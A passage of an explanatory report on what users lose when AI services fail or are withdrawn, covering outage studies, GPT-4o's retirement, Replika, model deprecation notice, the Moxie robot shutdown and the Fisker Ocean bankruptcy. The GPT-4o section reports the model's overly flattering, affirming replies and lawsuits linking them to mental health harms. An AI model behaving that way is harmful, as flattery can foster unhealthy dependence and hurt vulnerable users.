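The diary study also relied on volunteers. Oh and colleagues paid them about $48 each for the four days and asked for at least five diary entries a day. Six of the ten were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a private English teacher and the junior programmer. Some participants postponed tasks, and some gave up tasks such as organising information. The English teacher hadn't realised how much longer it would take to find materials, and got the work done by changing schedules or working overtime. Several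 participants avoided asking colleagues for help because they feared being a burden, but two who did ask found people more helpful than a chatbot. The study didn't measure output, so how much work the ten lost is unknown.

In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, Besanson and Todeschini (2026) report that 15.3% of respondents expected a significant impact at work if AI tools were unavailable, and 34.1% expected one in their personal lives if AI apps were unavailable. The paper dates from February 2026, but the responses were collected in September 2024. These percentages are based on 170 people from an online panel in four English-speaking countries. The question about personal life mentioned navigation apps, so some respondents may have been thinking of losing access to maps.

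The same paper also compares how many people want highly accurate AI at work and in personal life. The gap is 15.3 percentage points by one definition and 34.1 by a broader one, exactly matching the figures for unavailability. This may be a coincidence, but it could also be a copying error, so the survey is a poor basis for estimating how many people an outage would hurt.

### Why some people lose hours and others lose minutes

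One of METR's programmers avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. If the AI fails just as such a task begins and returns eight hours later, the programmer does best to wait and then finish the task two hours after that. The delay is eight hours. If the AI never returns, the programmer has to do the task by hand, and the delay is 18 hours. For a worker who picks the quicker option, the delay is

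delay = the smaller of h and (t₀ − t₁)

where h is the length of the outage, t₀ is the time the task takes without AI, and t₁ is the time it takes with AI. A support agent who needs 40 minutes for a chat without the assistant and 35 with it loses five minutes, whether the outage lasts an hour or a month.

This accounts for much of the disagreement between the studies. The support agents wrote every reply themselves or chose to accept a suggestion, and they learned as they went, so the gap between t₀ and t₁ was small and shrank with experience. The gap is large for people who hand over a whole task, as many programmers now do. They lose little working time in a ten-minute outage, but in a long one they lose nearly all of it. Wu's traders seem to have been in this position, since many released nothing on the day and some apparently caught up later.

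People respond differently to a permanent withdrawal than to a very long outage. Someone who expects the service back tomorrow puts the task off, as the diary participants did, but someone who knows it is gone has to find another service or learn to do the work, which is slow at first but gradually reduces t₀. Multiplying the losses from an eight-hour outage by the number of working days in a year would therefore be a poor estimate of the losses from a permanent withdrawal. The longest interruption in these studies, the Italian ban, lasted only four weeks.

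Loss of skill works in the other direction, by raising t₀. A programmer who once needed ten hours for the task without AI and now needs 20 will notice no difference as long as the AI works. Output may even be higher than ever. But when the service fails, the delay can be up to 18 hours instead of eight. If the Polish result does reflect lost skill, a drop in quality would also go unnoticed until the software was unavailable. A doctor working without it may take just as long but miss more.

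Whether a delay causes a loss depends on who is waiting for the work. A trading program released two days late may earn almost as much. But a customer in a live chat won't come back two days later, and a student's coding assignment will be overdue by then. The most vulnerable people are those who have handed a whole task to AI and whose client, patient or examiner can't wait.

### The missing figures on household income

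None of these studies measures how an interruption affects household income. They count programs, trades, code contributions, forecasts, minutes per chat and adenomas. Some of these are related to earnings, but often loosely. Many people contribute to public GitHub projects without pay, so a 6.4% fall in contributions may have cost Italian households very little.

The same fall in output can cost some people much more than others. A support agent on an hourly wage earns the same during an outage, and the employer bears the cost of slower chats. A freelance designer who charges $400 for a job may lose nothing if the client accepts it a day late, or the whole $400 if the client goes elsewhere. The designer could keep the fee by working late to meet the deadline, but a record of finished jobs would not show the lost evening.

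A small loss of income can be serious for a household with little to spare. Suppose a self-employed programmer takes home $3,000 a month and spends $2,700 of it on rent, food and debts. A 6.4% fall in income would take away $192 a month, nearly two-thirds of the $300 left over. A company could probably absorb the same percentage loss for a few weeks.

Unpaid work is missing too. People use chatbots to write to a landlord, fill in a benefits form or help a child with homework, and they can lose money if a failure makes them miss a deadline.

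Researchers could get better evidence by matching Wu's published outage registry with freelance platforms' records of what each worker was paid and when. They could then compare earnings on the day of an outage with earnings over the following month, which would show whether workers later made up the income they missed or lost it permanently.

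## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and other models people relied on

When a vendor retires a model, the chatbot or service usually keeps running on a newer one. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o this way in August 2025, reversed the decision, and withdrew the model again in February 2026. Unlike CrowdStrike's update, the change caused no crashes, and OpenAI called the replacement its most advanced model. But some users said they had lost a friend, and others said they had lost a way of working that they had spent months building.

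### Two removals in six months

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Yiwen Wu, 2026). Users saw it change during that time, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it too flattering.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Protests began within hours, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers had asked for the model back. GPT-4o returned as an option for subscribers.

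Users who chose GPT-4o did not always get it. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models mid-conversation if the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. People who had chosen GPT-4o for those conversations could not refuse the switch.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Nairametrics (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had earlier promised ample notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It also said that it had since improved the personality and creative abilities of its newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100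 million daily users.

The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of demand for GPT-4o. If OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT, most of them presumably had free accounts and could not choose the model. The figure also doesn't measure how much each user relied on it.

Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use GPT-4o for longer, until 3 April, in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, but on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The newest remaining version was a fixed copy from November 2024, so anyone who moved to the API to keep a familiar model got an older version.

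### What users said they had lost

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and classified all of them. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both.

Users who were attached to GPT-4o wrote about it as a particular individual. One had a companion called Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." People who used the model for work had more practical complaints. They had learned its quirks, written prompts to suit them and built routines around the results. One user who treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Others found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable for complex tasks.

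Yiwen Wu's study of the whole dispute covers 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship, 31% the style or quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equal substitute. Only 11% mentioned its help with work, study, creative projects or daily life, or a shared history of working together, and nearly two-thirds of these posts also mentioned trust or a relationship.

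The 11% is a rough figure. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, sorted these posts, and Yiwen Wu has so far published only a preliminary check of the reasons, in which one person independently classified 200 posts. For the category that includes work, that person's agreement with the majority of five AI models was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

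In both studies attachment came up more often than work, but that doesn't show which loss was more common among GPT-4o's users. A firm with a broken routine has more reason to repair it than to join a hashtag campaign. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and people write for effect on social media. Neither study measured lost hours or income.

Users seldom asked for money. In 46% of posts that made a demand, they wanted OpenAI to explain itself or accept responsibility. In 42% they wanted access kept or restored, and in about 1% they wanted compensation or another specific remedy. The way OpenAI made the change seems to have mattered a good deal. Lai found that users mentioned their rights in 52% of posts containing words such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with about 15% of other posts, though only 31 posts contained such words.

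### Replika in February 2023

A similar dispute arose earlier over Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role play, which had been a paid feature, without warning users. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man who had "married" his companion, Lily Rose, in the app after a three-year relationship. One day the chatbot began to reject his advances.

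The company had good reasons to change the app. Italy's data protection authority had objected that Replika did not check users' ages, and some people had complained of sexually aggressive companions, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*. The company later restored the feature for existing users only, a compromise much like OpenAI's return of GPT-4o to subscribers.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that users felt their companion's identity had ended, although the app was still running. The more strongly users felt this, the more likely they were to mourn the old companion and think less of the "new" one. A vendor can therefore cause this kind of loss with an ordinary update, without retiring anything.

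Whether users can fall back on another service depends partly on how they think of their companion. Lai recounts Jaime Banks's research on the closure of Soulmate, a companion app. Some users tried to recreate their companion elsewhere, while those who saw it as part of the app grieved as they would for a death. Most #keep4o posters were closer to the second group. Only 2.3% of the posts that Yiwen Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives.

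### When a business has built on one model

A business that builds on a model writes prompts for it, tests them, and connects the replies to other software. The next model may score higher on benchmarks and still respond differently to the same prompt. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, one developer wrote that a retiring Gemini model was the only one that did a certain task accurately. A newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, made things up 90% of the time on that task, according to the developer. This is one person's account, but the developer had a working product and said that thousands of logs showed the problem.

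Google's retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what a move involves. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, has the notice of 2 November 2026. From 1 December, Google would send all requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charge that model's prices. Customers had 29 days, and Google listed several changes that could break existing programs:

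- Google had removed the sampling settings, which control how much the replies vary.
- A choice of thinking levels replaced the setting that gave the model a numerical budget for reasoning.
- Programs could no longer write the opening words of the model's reply, a common way to force a fixed format.
- Google had changed the checks on function calling, which is how a model triggers actions in other software.

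Suppose a wholesaler uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to read suppliers' invoices and pass the totals to its accounting software. *Gemini migration guide*, a post on another Google forum, advises customers to update their code, repeat their evaluations and test offline before they switch. It doesn't say how long this takes. For one developer working on one system, a plausible schedule might be:

| Step | Working days |
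|---|---|
| Find every program and prompt that uses the old model | 1 |
| Replace the removed settings and repair the link to the accounts | 3 |
| Run 300 old invoices through the new model and check the totals | 3 |
| Rewrite the prompts that fail and run the 300 again | 5 |
| Run both models side by side on new invoices | 5 |
| Switch over and watch for errors | 2 |
| Total | 19 |

The test needs a few hundred invoices because errors are rare. If the new model misreads 3% of them, a test of 50 has a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) of finding no errors. A test of 300 would find about nine.

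The notice left 21 working days before the switch, or 20 in the United States because of Thanksgiving. A developer who started on the first morning and had no other work would have finished one system with a day or two to spare, but would not have had time to finish a second. Sixty days' notice gives about 43 working days, and six months' gives about 130.

Customers who missed the date still got answers, because Google rerouted their requests. Anthropic returns an error when a program requests a retired model. Make, a service for linking apps into automatic routines, warned users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that routines using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. An error stops the work at once, but the owner knows about it, whereas rerouting keeps the work going and could let wrong totals build up in the wholesaler's accounts for weeks before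 anyone noticed.

Backups go out of date as well. In *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*, a paying customer described in June 2026 a document-reading system that had stopped working. Its list of backup models still included Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, which Google had shut down on 1 June. The system tried both, as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cut a reply short.

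Customers who buy a model through another company also depend on that company's schedule. On 2 July 2026, GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) gave users of its Copilot coding assistant 29 days' notice before GitHub dropped both models. Google kept serving Gemini 2.5 Pro to its own customers for another four months.

### How much notice vendors give

The three largest vendors make quite different promises to developers. The figures below come from OpenAI's retirement page, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's release notes.

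| Vendor | Stated minimum notice | Notice given in recent cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised versions, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 183 days; GPT-4o: 92 days |
| Anthropic | 60 days for public models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days; Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Google | None in its release notes, which date each retirement separately | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 103 days; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days; Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 11 days |

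OpenAI has the most generous policy but does not seem to have followed it for GPT-4o. On 14 October 2026 it told developers that the remaining API versions would shut down on 14 January 2027, half the notice it promises for general models. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gives no reason on its page. It may have classed these versions as specialised.

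The company had also planned to close Evals, its tool for testing models, on 30 November. Developers who kept their tests there had to move them elsewhere before they could compare GPT-4o with its replacement.

The policy covers only the API. ChatGPT subscribers had 15 days to replace GPT-4o. Large organisations can get more time to adapt their work by temporarily turning on some older models, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

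Anthropic now promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model. An earlier version of its policy promised at least six months, and guaranteed that each model would be available until a stated date at least a year after launch. The company still publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each current model, usually about a year after release. A business choosing Claude Opus 5.5 in December 2026 can see that the model should last until at least 22 September 2027. That date is probably more useful for planning than a longer notice period.

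Google can replace its newest models soon after releasing them. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 at an introductory price that was to last until 31 December. On 8 October, eight weeks after launch, it began sending all requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the wholesaler had spent four weeks moving to Gemini 3.7 Flash, it could have used the result for only about four weeks. Moving between such closely related models should be easier, but it still requires testing. When Google announced on 1 December that it would replace Gemini 4 Argon two weeks later, it warned that the successor might take longer and cost more on complex tasks, even at the same price per unit of text.

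In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model, even after retirement, for at least as long as the company exists. So it could bring a retired model back, and it hopes to make past models public again at some point. But stored weights don't help a business whose software stops working in January.

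### Customers cut off by decision

Vendors can also withdraw a model from some customers and leave it running for others. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, to save capacity. It said the models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. Forty-five days later, it announced that it would retire Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash.

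Existing users could keep using the older model, but new users had to start with a newer one. For example, a freelancer hired to copy a client's working system into a new account would have had to adapt it to the newer model and test it again. Google did not say how many people it had turned away, and no one has measured the effect on their work.

OpenAI is phasing out self-service fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples, such as a firm's past replies to complaints. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it. In July it stopped new training for those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, which could exclude a business with seasonal work. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will also be unable to train new models.

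A fine-tuned model shuts down along with the model it is based on, so a firm that has fine-tuned GPT-4o will lose its version on 14 January, eight days after self-service training ends for everyone. The firm can keep its training examples and put some of them into prompts for a newer model, but it will have to test the results from the beginning.

### The argument over keeping old models

Vendors retire models mainly to free up computers for new ones. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to their number. Each model needs its own machines, with some to spare for busy periods, even if few people use it. Staff also have to keep it secure and compatible with the rest of the service. OpenAI gave reliability and a simpler choice of models as its reasons for a round of retirements in 2026, in an email that a developer copied into *Deprecation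 notice*.

Users can answer that some of them would pay to keep GPT-4o. If the 100,000 people in Fortune's estimate each paid $20 a month, OpenAI would receive $24 million a year. OpenAI hasn't published what the model costs to run, so outsiders can't tell whether this would cover it. Most of those people may also keep their subscriptions without GPT-4o, in which case keeping it would earn OpenAI very little extra. OpenAI sometimes offers developers dedicated computers on which a retired model can keep running. Developers have to arrange the price with its sales team, so this is probably an option only for large companies.

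Safety is a stronger reason to retire GPT-4o. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) lists eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The OECD's AI-generated summary presents the lawsuits as a cause of the retirement, but OpenAI did not mention them in its announcement. OpenAI had said earlier that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. VentureBeat reports that one critic saw the campaign to save GPT-4o as a sign of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement.

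That argument is too broad, because people also campaign to keep things that are good for them. In earlier interviews with 18 Replika users, cited by Yiwen Wu, researchers found that relationships with the chatbot could be rewarding and improve users' sense of wellbeing. About 13% of the #keep4o posts that made a demand objected to descriptions of users as addicted or deluded. Some users told Fortune that GPT-5.2 felt colder partly because of its extra safeguards. If GPT-4o did make vulnerable people dependent on it, they were the people who most needed a gradual and supported ending, and 15 days was very little time for one.

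A few posters wanted OpenAI to publish the model's weights so that anyone could run it. That would end the dependence on OpenAI, but the company could then never correct or withdraw a model that eight lawsuits link to serious harm. The danger also depends on how the model is used. A model whose flattery could harm a lonely person may be safe for reading invoices, so a vendor can reasonably withdraw it from a chatbot long before withdrawing it from business software. OpenAI in effect did this with GPT-4o, whose older versions will have stayed in the API for eleven months after it left ChatGPT.

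## When the maker goes out of business: the Moxie robot and the Fisker Ocean car

OpenAI is still in business and could put GPT-4o back into ChatGPT. But after a maker fails, there may be nobody with the money or the legal right to turn a product back on. Fisker, an American maker of electric cars, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, after building about 11,000 of its Ocean SUVs. Embodied, which made a talking robot for children called Moxie, ran out of money that December. Moxie needed Embodied's servers to talk, so only owners who could set up their own server could keep it going. Thousands of the Ocean cars are still on the road, but their owners have lost the warranty, the connection to Fisker's servers and much of what they paid.

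### What Moxie's owners heard

Moxie is about a foot tall, with large green eyes and the voice of a boy about eight years old. Embodied sold it to help children practise social skills such as taking turns and managing their feelings. According to *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), it had reached tens of thousands of American families.

The robot contained the motors, the animated face and the software for many of its activities. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* explains that Embodied's servers handled its conversation, which came from a large language model and needed a constant connection. Without the servers, Moxie could do little more than blink.

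Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported Embodied's closure on 10 December. Embodied told customers in its *Closing FAQs* that its lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute. The company didn't know when the robots would stop working but thought they would probably do so within days. Warranties, repairs and the parents' app would end too. Embodied included a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children.

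Moxie had sold for $799, and Embodied offered no refunds. The company said it would try to give priority for refunds to people who had ordered in the previous 30 days, some of them for Christmas, if someone bought the company or its assets. It told parents who were paying in instalments to contact their lender. Its terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time without notice, and it described its warning of the shutdown as a courtesy.

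Some parents posted videos of their children sobbing over the shutdown. Yang and colleagues searched three social media sites and found 11 different videos of the event, too few to show how common such distress was. They showed four of them to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible. Participants most often blamed the company, and their most common suggestion was that the robot should have worked offline. They split almost evenly on whether a company should have to keep such a service running after going out of business. Opponents cited business realities and the risk of unhealthy attachment. The videos probably made participants more sympathetic to the families, so support for such a requirement might be lower in a survey without the videos.

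### A replacement server at home

Embodied said in its notice that the cloud services "cannot be replicated locally". Within weeks, former members of its technical team were writing a program to do much of the services' work locally, as Techdirt's *Embodied Is Actually Trying To Release 'Moxie' Robots* reports. Embodied released the program, called OpenMoxie, in January 2025 and kept its own servers running until about the end of that month, so families had up to seven weeks, instead of a few days, before the servers shut down.

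Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* and DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the program with instructions, set out what an owner had to do:

1. Connect Moxie to the internet before Embodied's servers closed, and let it install one last over-the-air update. Without this, the robot could not use the new server.
2. Find a computer to run on the same home network as the robot.
3. Install Docker, a program that runs ready-made software packages, and type a few commands to download and start OpenMoxie.
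4. Open an account with OpenAI and pay for credit, because OpenMoxie uses OpenAI's models to recognise speech and hold conversations.

This restored the daily missions, the reading and the exercise sessions, but not some newer activities such as Story Maker. Parents could also write their own simple conversations. Embodied had no staff to help and referred people with questions to Reddit.

Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* reports that many users missed the update. A Moxie still in its box on 30 January could not have installed it. In an owners' forum thread called *Setting Up OpenMoxie for Your Moxie Robot*, someone asked about an unused robot, and another member doubted that it would work. One owner there was saving for a laptop and expected to wait six months or more, charging the robot for about an hour a day in the meantime.

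Nobody has published a count of the families who got OpenMoxie running. If there were 20,000 robots, 70% had the update, and one family in ten had a suitable computer and someone willing to type the commands, then 1,400 robots, or 7%, would have kept working. These percentages are guesses, but for most of the robots to keep working, the share of families able and willing to do this would have to be very high.

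Yang and colleagues call OpenMoxie damage control because it came late, was hard to install and had no support. That seems a little harsh on people who wrote it after the company had run out of money, though the criticism of the timing is fair. If Embodied had built the local server while it still had staff and customers, it could have tested the server with ordinary families and sent the update to every robot.

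OpenMoxie also depends on an outside company, since the robot can't hold a conversation if OpenAI's service is down or the credit runs out. But the program's code is public, so someone with the skill could connect it to a different model.

### Makers that found a buyer

Humane made a wearable assistant called the AI Pin, which cost $699 at launch. The company found a buyer, but this did not help most of its customers. In February 2025 HP agreed to pay $116 million for Humane's software, patents and many of its staff, but did not take on the Pin. Humane switched off the servers ten days after the announcement and gave refunds only to people who had received a Pin in roughly the previous three months.

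Buyers of robot vacuum cleaners have been luckier, largely because the machines have a button that starts them without the cloud. iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 with a plan to hand the company to Picea, its Chinese manufacturer and main lender. It told customers that the app and product support would continue. Neato, a smaller rival, closed in 2023. Its parent company, Vorwerk, promised to keep the cloud service running for five years but ended it after about two and a half. Owners lost the app and its schedules but could still start their vacuums with the button.

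Embodied was not the first home robotics company to have funding trouble. Anki closed in 2019, days after it failed to secure new financing, even though it had sold more than 1.5 million toy robots, IEEE Spectrum reported.

### Cars that could not change servers

A car has far more value left in it than a toy robot, so other companies had a reason to rescue the Ocean. Fisker had sold it for about $40,000 to $70,000 and still had about 3,000 unsold when it filed for bankruptcy. American Lease, which rents cars to ride-hail drivers in New York, agreed to buy them for up to $46.5 million. The Fisker Owners Association, a volunteer group formed the same month as the bankruptcy, gave the sale conditional support. A large working fleet would create a market for the spare parts that private owners also needed.

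Shortly before the final court hearing in October 2024, American Lease learned that Fisker could not move the cars to another company's server. Silicon UK's *Fisker Unable To Migrate EV Data To New Owner's Server* quotes American Lease's emergency objection that control "cannot, as a technical matter, be 'ported'". American Lease had already paid tens of millions of dollars. *Fisker Ocean Vehicle Data 'Impossible' To Port To Another Server* (Dnistran, 2024) reported that the company wanted to withdraw if it could not use its own server.

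A connected car usually stores the internet address of its maker's server and a digital certificate for recognising it. The car ignores other servers, which protects the driver from hackers. To move the car to a new server, the maker has to write and test an update with the new address and certificate, sign it with a secret key so that the car will accept it, and repair any car on which it fails. The Drive's *Fisker Buyer Will Pay for Critical EV Service Data, Saving Bankruptcy Deal* says Fisker failed to make the transfer because it lacked money. That fits the technical explanation, because a bankrupt company has few engineers left to do this work.

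The parties settled within days, with American Lease agreeing to pay another $2.5 million over five years for continued access. Davis Polk's *Fisker confirms and consummates chapter 11 plan*, an account by Fisker's lawyers, says American Lease would fund and run the Fisker cloud for five years from 1 January 2025, and that existing owners would stay connected too. *Fisker Ocean EVs Will Remain Cloud-Connected After All* (Dnistran, 2024) reports that a co-founder of the owners' association called this a guarantee of five years of connectivity.

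Privately owned cars stayed connected until April 2025. According to Electrek's *Fisker went bankrupt and owners built open source car company*, American Lease and the association had only an unsigned handshake agreement. American Lease asked the association to pay 58% of the running costs, including mobile data and Microsoft's cloud services. The association wanted itemised bills, American Lease refused, and the private cars lost their connection.

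The 58% may simply have been based on the number of cars. Electrek reports that the association had 4,000 members, and American Lease had about 2,800 Oceans, so at one car each, the members owned roughly 59% of the combined total. American Lease's software contractor, indiGO Technologies, had expected to look after only the rental fleet but became responsible for thousands of private cars as well. Still, a volunteer group could reasonably ask what it was paying for. The sums were probably modest. If $2.5 million had covered the whole cost, that would have been $500,000 a year, or about $45 a year for each of the 11,000 cars.

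Owners were still driving their Oceans every day more than a year after the cars lost their connection to Fisker's servers. The Drive had expected the cars to remain drivable without data from the servers but to lose remote access, diagnostics and over-the-air updates. Electrek seems to overstate the problem when it writes that nearly every system in the Ocean, including the brakes and airbags, needed to contact the servers from time to time, and that the cars lost critical functions without them.

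### Owners as mechanics

Losing updates was serious because the Ocean's software was unfinished. In Fisker's last months, its engineers rushed out a large update that included fixes for safety recalls. Some owners said it bricked their cars, according to Bloomberg's *Why NYC has a fleet of new EVs from a dead carmaker*. indiGO later split the update into three parts, which installed more easily.

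The Fisker Owners Association's *How we got here* describes another fault, which began in November 2024. The central screen kept restarting, and the only remedy was to replace an expensive module. By January the association had a software fix. It has also arranged bulk purchases of key fobs, which had cost about $1,000 each, and released new software for using a phone as a key. Groups connected with the owners set up parts suppliers in California and Europe. In June 2026 the association recorded the first installation of a newer version of the car's operating system.

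Fisker promised hands-free driving for the Ocean but never delivered it. Tsui (2026) reports in *Fisker Went Out Of Business Before Giving The Ocean Hands-Free Driving* that an outside company, Comma AI, is adding support for the Ocean to its driver-assistance kits, which it sells for more than 325 car models.

This record is impressive, but it requires a lot from owners. Association membership starts at $400 a year. The Fisker Owners Association's *Buying a Fisker Ocean in 2026* (2026) warns that anyone uneasy about relying on independent technicians and community knowledge should not buy the car. Some Oceans remain bricked, windshields are scarce, and insurers have written cars off after minor accidents. Moxie's owners had fewer resources, and not many people will pay $400 a year to maintain a $799 robot that a child may soon outgrow.

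Recall repairs also continued after the bankruptcy, because a car maker's duty to remedy safety defects gave the government a reason to intervene. Fisker first planned to charge owners for the labour, but agreed to cover all the costs of two recalls after the US Department of Justice said the charge was illegal, according to Carscoops' *Fisker's Bankruptcy Plan Approved, Owners Won't Have To Pay For Recall Repairs* (2024). The dispute over the cloud also blocked a recall that needed a software update. In a notice to owners, Fisker set 30 June 2026 as the last day to enrol for recall repairs or reimbursement. In September the association was still telling buyers to check whether a car built before February 2024 had received its replacement water pump.

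### Drivers who rent and owners who borrowed

American Lease's drivers seem to have lost little, mainly because they don't own the cars. Bloomberg found them paying $330 a week in August 2025, less than for a comparable petrol Toyota. One driver, Ruben Baldera, charged his Ocean cheaply at night, and his only complaint was a cabin light that came on by itself. Other drivers had windows that stuck and needed a reset at the company's base in the Bronx. A sensitive camera sometimes put the car into park when the driver turned around.

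No one has published figures for these drivers' earnings. For a driver who works six days a week, the rent works out to $55 per working day, so missing a day's work costs $55 plus that day's fares, unless American Lease waives the rent. A driver whose car keeps failing can return it.

American Lease bore the cost of the delay. Software problems kept the fleet from starting work until March 2025, about five months after the court approved the plan. If 1,000 cars could have started 20 weeks earlier at $330 a week each, the company missed $6.6 million in rent. The real figure is probably lower, since the cars would have needed licences and preparation anyway. By August more than 1,000 cars were working, and the company hoped to reach 2,200 to 2,500.

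Private owners bore the loss in value themselves. Brownell (2026) reported in *Here's How Much A 2023 Fisker Ocean Has Deprecated In Three Years* that by June 2026 a 2023 Ocean had lost over 75% of its value in three years, and trade-in prices were lower still. Electric cars tend to lose value quickly, so the bankruptcy doesn't explain all of the loss.

The fall in value could leave owners with loans owing more than their car was worth. Suppose someone bought an Ocean for $60,000, borrowing $50,000 over six years at 6% interest. After three years, the owner still owes about $27,000. If the car has lost 75% of its value, it sells for $15,000, and the owner needs about another $12,000 to pay off the loan.

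Some borrowers got relief through their lender, JPMorgan Chase, which had financed cars under the name Fisker Finance. Bankruptcy shielded Fisker from lawsuits, so the law firm Hagens Berman brought claims against the bank under the Holder Rule. This federal rule makes a lender liable for a buyer's claims against the seller when the lender and seller worked together on the loan. The buyer can recover no more than they have paid on the loan. The firm says in its *Fisker Ocean Frequently Asked Questions* that the laws it relied on seemed to apply only to Chase.

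Chase settled and offered to buy back bricked cars. Each owner's letter gave a fixed price, but the amounts varied, Kelley Blue Book reported. Other borrowers could sell their cars to Rivian, another electric-car maker, or trade them in for one of its models. Carscoops thought the offer was probably worth thousands of dollars more than an ordinary sale, but it gave nothing to people who had already sold. The Autopian cautioned that it might not clear all of an owner's remaining debt.

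A buyer who borrowed from Chase therefore had a claim against a solvent bank, while one who paid cash had a claim only against Fisker. Moxie buyers with instalment plans might have been able to use the same rule if Embodied had arranged the credit.

### Why customers come near the end of the queue

When a company fails, the law sets the order in which its creditors are paid from what is left. Secured lenders are first, up to the value of the property that secures their loans. The costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers' fees, are next, followed by certain wages and taxes. Customers with claims for a broken warranty usually come after that, as general unsecured creditors, along with suppliers and unsecured lenders. Shareholders are paid last.

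Suppose a robot maker closes with $10 million in assets, all of which secure a bank loan of $8 million:

| Creditors | Owed | Receive |
|---|---|---|
| Secured bank | $8 million | $8 million |
| Bankruptcy costs, wages and taxes | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Customers, suppliers and other unsecured creditors | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Shareholders | whatever remains | nothing |

Unsecured creditors get five cents on the dollar, so a customer with a valid claim for an $800 robot receives $40. American law gives limited priority to people who paid for goods that never arrived, so a parent still waiting for a robot could be paid before a parent whose robot arrived and then stopped working.

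CVI Investments, a secured lender to Fisker, had a claim of more than $180 million (Los Angeles Times, 2024), nearly four times what American Lease agreed to pay for the fleet. *EV maker Fisker to be liquidated* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) put the expected total of all claims at more than $1 billion. Paying creditors strictly in order of priority could have left unsecured creditors with almost nothing, but CVI accepted a settlement that split the remaining assets between two trusts. The trust that favours CVI holds the designs and software, while the one that favours unsecured creditors holds mainly Fisker's legal claims against others.

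Owners in Sweden received a payout from a separate bankruptcy there. Alvarez (2026), in *Fisker's Swedish bankruptcy closes, Ocean owners get back about $4,300 each*, reports that they each claimed 147,800 kronor for warranties, undelivered parts and other obligations, and received about 41,000, or 28%. The estate held roughly 6 million kronor, and the 2.5 million left after priority creditors were paid was enough for only about 60 such payments.

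Secured lenders have a decent argument for being repaid first. They lend to risky young companies because they can take the property if the loan fails, and without that right there might be fewer such companies, or more expensive loans. But a lender can study the accounts and negotiate, which a parent buying a robot can't do. The parent has also paid in advance for years of service, which is in effect an unsecured loan to the company, made without knowing it.

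Customers whose products depend on the company's servers have a further problem. They most need the servers to keep running, but the people winding up the company have to raise money for creditors, and running servers that bring in no income uses up that money. A court can turn a broken promise of service into a claim for money, but a $40 payment would not restore a robot's ability to talk.

### Code in escrow

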